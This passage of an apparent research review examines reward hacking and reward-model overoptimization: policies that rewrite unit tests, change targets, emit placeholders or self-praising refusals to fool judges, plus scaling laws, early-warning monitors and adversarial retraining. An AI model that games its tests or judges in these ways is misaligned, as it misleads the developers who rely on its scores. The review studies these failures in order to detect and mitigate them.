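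After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but exploitation rose sharply in several of them within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Contamination made exploitation much more likely in some models but did not guarantee it.

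To test the effect of the share of contaminated examples with the amount of data held fixed, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were contaminated. In all three models, exploitation began later at 5% than at the higher shares. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share affected only the timing, and exploitation eventually reached about 80% in every case. In Qwen2.5-3B, it also affected the final level, with exploitation levelling off at about 19% with 5% contamination and at 45% to 52% with more.

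The share of cheating examples may matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on roughly 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 among 2,000. However, the larger set contained many more honest solutions and may have made the model better at solving the puzzle, which would have reduced the advantage of cheating.

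Fine-tuning can also affect which hole a policy exploits. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B, which was first fine-tuned on the contaminated data, almost always rewrote the test. The models also differ in size, but we would expect this result if fine-tuning raised the propensity for one exploit more than the other.

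### Errors that training cannot exploit

Some errors are never exploited because no output can reliably trigger them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the judge. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with a chosen probability p, flipped every test result for all the answers to that problem, so that passes became failures and failures became passes.

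Flipping all the results reverses every advantage, so the average training signal shrinks to 1 − 2p of its normal size, just as independent random errors shrink the gap between correct and wrong answers. In the main experiment with Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free score up to p = 0.2, was 2 points lower at p = 0.3, and fell substantially at p = 0.4. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval at p = 0.2 runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

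Errors in single answers or single tests appeared more harmful than flipping whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, single errors lowered the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86, while whole-group flips lowered it only to 0.891. Errors in single answers change which answers in a group look better than the others, whereas a whole-group flip leaves the ranking either fully right or fully reversed. Most of these results come from only one or two runs each.

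Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. Training reached a best score of 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters but only 0.704 with one of 4 billion. The experiment cannot show whether the smaller judge was exploited or made more mistakes.

The results for random errors say little about holes because the experiment deliberately left out persistent blind spots.

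### Why exploitation can look sudden

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. The judge received a research question and the abstract of a real paper that addressed it, and gave a reward of 1 if the proposed idea matched the paper's. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training questions), then rose sharply and reached almost 1 by epoch 11.

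The policy had learned to write a placeholder such as "... your answer here ..." rather than better ideas. The judge replaced the placeholder with an idea taken from the abstract, compared that idea with the same abstract and found a match. The researchers discovered this by reading outputs that had earned the full reward, and then changed the judge.

Steady growth can produce this kind of jump. If an exploit's log-odds rise at a constant rate, its share of outputs takes as long to grow from 0.1% to 5% as from 5% to about 73%. The first stretch is almost invisible on a chart of average reward. The policy may also have trained for a long time before the exploit was first rewarded.

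Salimi and colleagues eventually used a judge in which two language models debate each idea before a third decides. On 177 examples labelled by experts, including some exploits from earlier training, it accepted no bad ideas but rejected 70% of the good ones. The reported accuracy implies that about 120 of the examples were bad, so the true false-positive rate could still be about 2.5%. Training may also lead a policy to kinds of output that the examples did not include.

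### Can developers see exploitation coming?

Beigi and colleagues looked for changes in a policy before exploitation became common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, grading its solutions with tests that had three known holes. At regular intervals, they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why a wrong solution would pass. Two other language models scored its answers.

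The model's score for assessing correctness passed a set threshold at about step 27, its score for predicting the tests' verdict at step 47, and its score for explaining exploits at step 103. Exploitation reached the 25% threshold at step 164. The rate at which the model scored highly on all three questions about a set of known exploits reached 35% at about step 124, which would have given 40 steps of warning.

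The combined score helped predict later exploitation beyond what the current exploitation rate showed. When the policy exploited the holes less than 5% of the time but had a high combined score, exploitation averaged 37% twenty steps later. When it already exploited them 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score, exploitation averaged 25% after the same interval.

However, by the time the warning came, the policy had already discovered an exploit, though exploitation was not yet common. In one example, the policy was already submitting an exploit at step 40 and describing it as a correct solution. How far ahead the warning comes also depends on the two thresholds, and Beigi and colleagues chose 35% to describe their results and did not test it as an alarm level.

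A more serious limitation is that the questions rely on examples of known exploits, and developers who have such examples can often fix the hole directly. The experiments do not show whether the same questions would warn developers of an exploit nobody has seen.

Wang and colleagues tested a way to find when exploitation begins without already knowing the bias. They gave a language-model agent the prompts, outputs and scores from the six CHERRL runs in which exploitation occurred, and it located the onsets with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined selected steps separately missed three of the six. The agent searched the complete logs after training, so it could not warn of exploitation in advance.

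A model that has exploited a hole before can also start exploiting it again much faster. Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was exploiting holes in about 40% of its outputs to an accurate reward, and the rate fell to 3%. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty tests, and the rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model's ability to recognize and explain exploits had barely declined in the meantime.

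## How fast does optimization spoil a reward model's scores?

An exploit such as a lone brace or a rigged test function is easy to recognize and count. A reward model that gives numerical scores can also fail gradually. It might rate long, confident answers slightly too highly, so training makes answers a little longer and more confident at every step. The score keeps rising, while quality improves at first and then gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. There may be no clear moment when an exploit first appears, so they plot quality against the amount of optimization and look for the peak.

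### Measuring optimization in nats

The usual measure of optimization is the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from. For each output, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and take the logarithm, then average over the new policy's outputs. For example, a policy that produces only the top 1% of its original outputs, in their original proportions, has made each of them 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

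Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a reward model without any training. It draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. If there are no ties, best-of-n makes that output n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average of ln u over the chosen outputs is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

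ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. When n is large, multiplying it by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound for language models, because a policy can produce the same output more than once. If the policy has only four possible answers to a question, all equally likely, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true KL divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing.

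### The 2022 overoptimization laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning (PPO), and scored the results with the gold model.

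With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Both values differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βe^(α/β − 1).

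If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n can therefore pass its peak quite easily, but drawing enough samples to lose the whole gain is infeasible.

Reinforcement learning has no such protection. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If d is exactly proportional to steps, their formula predicts that a policy will have lost 39% of its peak gain by twice the step at which it peaked, and all of it by 2.7 times that step. A policy that peaked at step 200 would be back where it started at about step 540.

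Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support and can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither score. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

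### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in β can move the peak a long way. If α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the best gain by about a third.

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that, more new data helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

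Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model where the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. A developer should therefore let K grow only as fast as ln(pM), where p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, this comes to about 5.7 nats. Doubling the data justifies only 0.7 nats more.

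They tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they found the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that score. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Both versions imply that returns on data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%.

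The law gives an upper limit on how much a policy can gain, but it does not predict how far quality will fall if optimization continues past the peak. It also has not been tested on the changes in output that training causes, because Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy.

### What happens with language-model judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that Gao and colleagues did not test, which learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results from these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve.

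Two studies tracked the gold score while training policies against judges that are language models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini as the judge, which checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the gold standard. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write stories and rated them with Elo scores, which come from pairwise comparisons.

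| Policy | Task | Peak gold score | Later gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B (Raychev and colleagues) | Stories | 803 Elo, near step 320 | 501 Elo at step 460 |
| 8B (Yang and colleagues) | Medical questions | 31.2%, near step 240 | 28.2% on average over steps 400–600 |
| 8B (Yang and colleagues) | Science questions | 67.5%, near step 200 | about 46% at step 600 |

In all three cases the training judge's score kept rising after the gold score peaked. A judge that overrated every answer by the same amount could not produce this pattern, because it would still rank the answers correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n.

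These runs confirm the shape of the 2022 curves but do not test the formulas, because that would require reliable measurements of KL divergence. The number of steps to the peak varies widely. Training used 384 stories per step, and the story-writing policy peaked after about 123,000 stories. A policy twice its size, trained against the same judge, peaked near step 130, after about 50,000 stories, while two smaller ones were still near their best at the end of the run. These differences may be consistent with the finding that policy size barely affects the KL divergence at the peak, since a larger policy might change more at each step. But a safe number of steps for one policy may be too many for another.

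A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was also a poor predictor of how well it trained a policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the immediate judges produced policies with higher peak gold scores in seven of eight comparisons. Training one reasoning judge for longer raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it worse at training a policy.

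However, the gold standard in this study was also a judge that answers immediately, so it may share the preferences of the judges it favored. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the immediate judges in 42, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

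*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* seems to find the opposite. Among its judges that answered immediately, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones delayed the fall in gold score and raised the peak, but every policy eventually collapsed. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed steeply, and never fell.

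The steep climb came from the self-praising refusals described earlier, not from better answers. Both the judge and the gold standard wrongly gave these refusals high scores. A version of this trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated one such policy's creative writing above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

This effect depended on an earlier training stage in which the judges learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning. When the researchers left out that stage, the judges still reasoned, but the gold score fell as usual. Imitation probably gave the judges some of the gold model's blind spots, so that outputs that fooled the judges also fooled the gold model. A rising gold score is weaker evidence of real improvement the more closely the judge resembles the gold model.

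### Why the tail of the error matters

Ordinary noise in a numerical score, like random errors in pass-or-fail verdicts, slows improvement but does not reverse it. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any increase in score is real improvement, however hard we optimize.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result depends on how often very large errors occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error. Selecting outputs above an ever-higher score threshold then eventually gives no better quality than picking at random.

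Weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality as far as we like if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Light-tailed means that large errors become exponentially rare.

Heavy tails also make a KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could behave normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise produce outputs with errors above 1,000. Its average score would rise by about 1, but its KL divergence from the original policy would be only about 0.013 nats. Producing an output with an error above a million once in a million times would raise the score by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the tail were exponential instead, the divergence would be about 1 nat in either case. A heavy tail therefore lets the score rise a lot while the policy hardly changes and quality stays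 the same.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score random text, and one of the two to score 16,000 ordinary outputs from a language model. The scores for the ordinary outputs were light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This is reassuring about common errors, but an exploit found in one output in a million would probably not appear in 16,000 samples.

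Light tails are not enough to guarantee good results either. The judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* could give only scores from 0 to 9, so their errors could not be heavy-tailed, yet the gold score still collapsed under many of them. The guarantee also requires the judge's error to be independent of quality. If it is, selecting for a high score can never push average quality below where it started, because a better output is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. When training produces a policy worse than the original, the judge must be overrating bad outputs the most.

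### Searching through the judge's gradients

Sampling can find only errors that the policy has a realistic chance of producing. Kwa and colleagues avoided this limit by using gradients through one of the reward models to search for 133-token strings that it would score highly. They found some, but the original language model had only about a 1 in 10^582 chance of writing the best one. A policy that used that string in 1% of its outputs would raise its average score by less than 0.03, and its KL divergence from the original model would be more than 13 nats. Sampling would never find such a string, and a policy that did find it would gain nothing from using it under a KL penalty.

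In image generation, developers can also use these gradients to train the generator, by backpropagating through the reward model. *ReDiF* (2025) explains why this might exploit a reward model more directly than reinforcement learning does. Under the same conditions, both methods estimate the same average gradient. But backpropagation follows the reward model's exact gradient for every image, including any direction that raises the score without improving the picture. Reinforcement learning follows that direction only on average, with noise from random sampling, and usually limits the size of each update.

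Like the work of Clark and colleagues, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) reports higher rewards in fewer steps than earlier methods. As a precaution against overoptimization, its method sends the gradient back through only a random number of the generator's steps.

The decline can also come early. In *FewStepRL* (2026), two methods that use reward gradients to tune a video generator reached their best scores on measures of visual quality separate from the training reward within 100 iterations, or about six to seven hours. Those scores then fell while the training reward continued to rise. Images in *VARD* (2025) show that after 500 steps of backpropagation without a KL penalty, the generator was producing texture-like noise instead of what the prompts described.

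Reinforcement learning can fail just as early. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator with GRPO on HPSv2, a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. The score kept rising, but around step 160 image quality collapsed and colors became heavily oversaturated. The researchers partly blame the way GRPO scales advantages, which turns tiny, meaningless score differences into large training signals once all the images for a prompt score almost the same. Reinforcement learning can also find specific exploits. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a generator that was asked for a certain number of animals learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals.

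These step counts do not show that backpropagation spoils images sooner. Image quality could have declined long before step 500, and the experiments differ in more than the training method. A step of backpropagation also usually raises the score more than a step of reinforcement learning does, so image quality should peak and decline in fewer steps even if backpropagation exploits the reward model no more than reinforcement learning does. A fairer test would compare the quality of images from the two methods at the same training score, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

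### Do KL penalties and ensembles remove the peak?

In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalized policy settled at a lower KL divergence, but its gold score was no better than an unpenalized policy's at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with its largest immediate judge, and the gold score fell in every case. A penalty can also lower quality if training has not yet reached the peak. When Raychev and colleagues weakened a similar constraint from 0.1 to 0.002, the best gold score rose from about 378 to 1,122 Elo.

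Image generators show a similar pattern. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that periodically resetting some of the network's neurons worked better than a KL penalty. Clark and colleagues instead waited until training had finished and then shrank its changes to the model by a quarter, which partly undoes the overoptimization.

Ensembles address the reward model's errors more directly. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. An output that only one model overrates then gets a low score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this practically eliminated the decline under best-of-n. Under reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. These results cover only the amount of optimization tested,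 and with more, quality might still have peaked and then declined.

An ensemble can require fairly little compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single reward model with three separate output layers reached gold scores similar to those from three complete models. But an ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If they all learned the same mistake from the same data, even the lowest of their scores will be too high.

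Yang and colleagues tried a related method that left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the judge's reward at each step. On science questions, this reduced the fall in gold score from 21.5 points to 18.0 with 30% left out and 16.4 with 50%. The gold score still peaked near step 200, so the method did not delay the decline.

Another approach is to penalize unfamiliar outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested this with best-of-n on school mathematics problems. With ordinary reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, but with the penalty it kept rising over the range tested. However, the penalty may cause a policy to miss good answers that are unusual.

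### Why a peak does not count holes

A peak in the gold score shows that the judge overrates at least some outputs that the policy can reach. It also limits how rare those outputs could have been at the start. Suppose that, for a given prompt, a policy has a KL divergence of 6 nats and half of its outputs belong to one overrated class. The original policy must have produced that class at least once in about 650,000 outputs, because raising a rarer class to half of all outputs would have taken more than 6 nats. The curve can therefore give a lower bound on a class's propensity, but only after someone has identified the class.

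The curve cannot show how many such classes there are. If one exploit appears in 30% of outputs and lowers their quality by one point, the average falls by 0.3 points. The average would fall by the same amount if ten exploits each lowered quality by one point in a different 3% of outputs, or if every output lost 0.3 points, so all three cases could produce the same curve.

The smooth rise and fall in gold score is an average over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave differently. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, which suggests that the gold model makes mistakes too.

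*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four possible patterns as optimization increases: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Quality can rise steadily even while the policy exploits holes in the reward model, as long as the real improvements outweigh the damage. A developer who stops optimizing when quality peaks may therefore still have a policy that exploits several holes.

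Some kinds of deterioration also don't point to a hole in the judge. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that image generators lose variety because training maximizes the average reward, which favors producing only the highest-scoring image. This would happen even with a perfect judge of individual images. A gold standard that rates outputs one at a time can miss this loss of variety. For example, in one of the story-writing runs with a high gold score, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

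## Do the holes run out as they are patched?

When the gold score falls, developers can repair the judge and train again. Whether they ever finish depends on how many holes there are and whether new ones appear. A judge might have a finite number of holes, with fewer left after every repair. Changes to the judge and faulty repairs might also keep opening new ones. Or there might be so many rare holes that repairing the ones that turn up hardly changes how many are left.

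Each possibility implies a different discovery curve. Suppose developers search at a steady rate and immediately repair every hole they find. In the finite case, the judge starts with 40 holes, and each has a 10% chance of being found in any week. In the refilled case, the same judge gains one new hole a week. In the long-tail case, the total number of holes found grows with the logarithm of time, at a rate chosen to match the finite case over the first ten weeks.

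| Weeks | Finite stock: holes found | Refilled stock: holes found | Long tail: holes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| 11–20 | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| 21–30 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 91–100 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With a refilled stock, discoveries level off at one a week, the rate at which new holes appear. With a finite stock they stop, and with a long tail they become rarer but never stop. After 30 weeks, the developers could probably recognize a refilled stock, but they couldn't tell a finite stock from a long tail.

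Patching a long tail of rare holes can still be worthwhile. If the policy is fixed, patching lowers the rate of exploits even when it barely reduces the number of holes, in line with the N/(eT) limit. However, training can make a rare exploit common.

### Evidence from operating systems

Security researchers disagreed about whether vulnerabilities run out. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla treated each release of a program as having a fixed set of vulnerabilities and fitted reliability growth models to the dates when they were reported. The data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. He found no convincing decline in the rate for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Reports did become rarer for Red Hat 6.2, but other factors could explain that.

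Rescorla's concern was whether publishing and fixing a vulnerability does any good. Publication lets attackers exploit machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. It therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the same vulnerability, C_priv is the damage done while only attackers know about it, and C_pub is the damage done after publication. If C_priv is a quarter of C_pub, p has to exceed 80%. When the stock of vulnerabilities is nearly endless, two people are unlikely to find the same one, so p is small.

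This argument applies poorly to judges because policies don't find holes at random. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the first hole exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, so a similar policy would probably find the same hole again if nobody repaired it.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied to Rescorla with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities found between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one through the source code to the version that introduced it. 87 of them (62%) were already present when the study began. The table groups their counts into three periods of about two and a half years each.

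| Period | Original vulnerabilities found | Newer vulnerabilities found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| Second | 33 | 23 | 56 |
| Third | 15 | 18 | 33 |

At a constant rate of discovery, about 29 of OpenBSD's original vulnerabilities would have been found in each period. The fall from 39 to 15 is unlikely to be due to chance, and Ozment and Schechter also found strong evidence of a decline in their own tests. But the total showed no improvement for the first five years, because vulnerabilities in newer code offset the decline in old ones.

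The depletion was slow. The median original vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began, and longer if many remained undiscovered. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated from a smaller data set that depletion started earlier and went faster, but the larger study replaced that estimate.

Nobody recorded how many people were searching OpenBSD, how skilled they were or how long they spent, so part of the decline could reflect less searching. Ozment and Schechter also chose OpenBSD as a favorable case. If its vulnerabilities had shown no sign of running out, those of less carefully maintained systems presumably wouldn't either. Finding a decline in OpenBSD is weaker evidence about other systems than finding no decline would have been.

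Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended this result in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the web browser Firefox for nine. Both became less vulnerable with age, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. This suggests that the improvement came at least partly from removing old vulnerabilities, and that developers keep adding new ones.

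Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, point out that fixes should become rarer if vulnerabilities become fewer and harder to fix. They examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for the related program Tomcat. In Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people making fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean that fewer vulnerabilities were left to fix, or that fewer people were working on them.

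Continuous fuzzing shows more clearly that new code adds bugs as old ones are fixed. In Zhu and Böhme's study, 77% of the bugs found were regressions (bugs from recent code changes), whereas most of the vulnerabilities in OpenBSD were old. One likely reason is that a fuzzer soon finds the old bugs it can easily reach, so most of its later finds have to come from new code.

### Retraining a classifier and a Go program

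A software patch often changes only a few lines of code, but developers usually repair a learned judge by retraining it on examples of the exploit, which can change its verdict on any input. Retraining might therefore close similar holes that nobody has found, or open new ones.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how much retraining a classifier slowed down people searching for its mistakes. They built the classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Over three rounds, contractors wrote continuations containing injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to its training data. In the first round, the contractors worked unaided. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased their successful examples. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced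 the classifier and suggested replacements.

After training on about 19,000 labeled examples from these attacks, the classifier took about twice as long to fool. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, though the 95% confidence interval for the 44-minute average runs from 31 to 67 minutes.

If the contractors had searched at random, a doubled search time would mean that the chance of hitting any remaining failure had halved. The number of failures might have fallen much less, since the common ones account for most of that chance. The remaining failures also seemed milder. One passage that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand. The worst of ten that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. However, the researchers could still construct more obvious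 failures with different strategies from the contractors'.

None of this progress would have shown up in ordinary test data. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples from ordinary stories.

Most of the remaining weaknesses appeared to predate retraining. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, which would be unlikely if retraining had created the weaknesses. This makes it more likely that the classifier always had a long tail of rarely found weaknesses than that retraining kept adding new ones, although three rounds can't rule out a large but finite number.

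A later study of the board game Go went through more rounds and recorded how much computing each new attack took. An opponent could get KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, to form a ring of stones around a small group, and could then capture the whole ring because KataGo did not detect the danger. A program trained to do this won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it otherwise played so badly that it lost to amateurs.

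Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness in nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving. They then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, which searched very little before each move at first and more later. Search is measured in visits, and computing is measured in days on one V100 graphics processor.

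| Round | Cost of defense (GPU-days) | Cost of new attack (GPU-days) | Most visits faced in attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The compute needed for an attack did not rise steadily, and the raw figures are hard to compare because the researchers stopped the rounds at different points. The first attacker reached 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days, whereas the last took 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512. Later attacks therefore seem to have needed several times as much compute, but they did not run out. Even the one that needed the most took less than the original attack, which had taken 2,223 GPU-days to train from scratch.

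Some of the attacks in the middle rounds were probably weak because of bad luck. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly, but the final attacker beat every earlier version of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weaker attackers got stuck refining a poor strategy. They also think that a better training schedule would have saved about 420 GPU-days in round 4.

The defenses did help. The final attacker beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original attack against the original program. A fresh attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

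Repairing a known exploit took much less compute than finding another. The nine defenses took 282 GPU-days in total and the nine attacks took 5,114. Each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers when it had at least 16 visits, so the repairs lasted. Similarly, after KataGo's developer added positions from two new attacks to the program's training, the attacks' success rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then used another 293 GPU-days to adapt an older attacker, and it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

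All nine attackers in the main experiment exploited a ring of stones, but they varied its size, its position and the group inside it. A person who knows how to stop one version can stop them all, whereas KataGo seemed to need separate training for each. We could therefore count one hole that was never closed or nine that were, depending on how broadly we define a hole. A discovery curve for a judge has the same problem if developers count each new wording of an exploit as a new exploit.

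The weaknesses again seem to have been there from the start. Attackers trained against a late version of KataGo usually beat earlier versions too. This evidence is slightly biased towards old weaknesses, because each attacker started from the previous one and may have kept some of its tactics. But one of the attacks that KataGo's developer trained it against did not involve a ring, and he found that older versions misjudged the same positions.

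### Retraining reward models

Ziegler and colleagues had tried and failed to train a language model to attack their classifier. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) succeeded against reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write answers that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. A large disagreement suggested that the target was overrating a bad answer.

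They tested the attack on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed that the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of the pairs they compared. Each model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then tried to repair a smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward model. They added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked.

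The repaired reward model also took longer to exploit in normal training. Policies stayed better than the original model for two to three times as many steps as they did with a conventional reward model, where performance peaked at around step 80. Further rounds brought little improvement. In a separate test with a gold reward model, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 needed for ordinary training.

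The attack could have stopped working while many holes remained, because it cannot find a bad answer that both reward models overrate. Its examples were also rather alike, and adding many more than 1,000 of them made the trained policies worse, possibly because the reward model overfit to a narrow set of mistakes.

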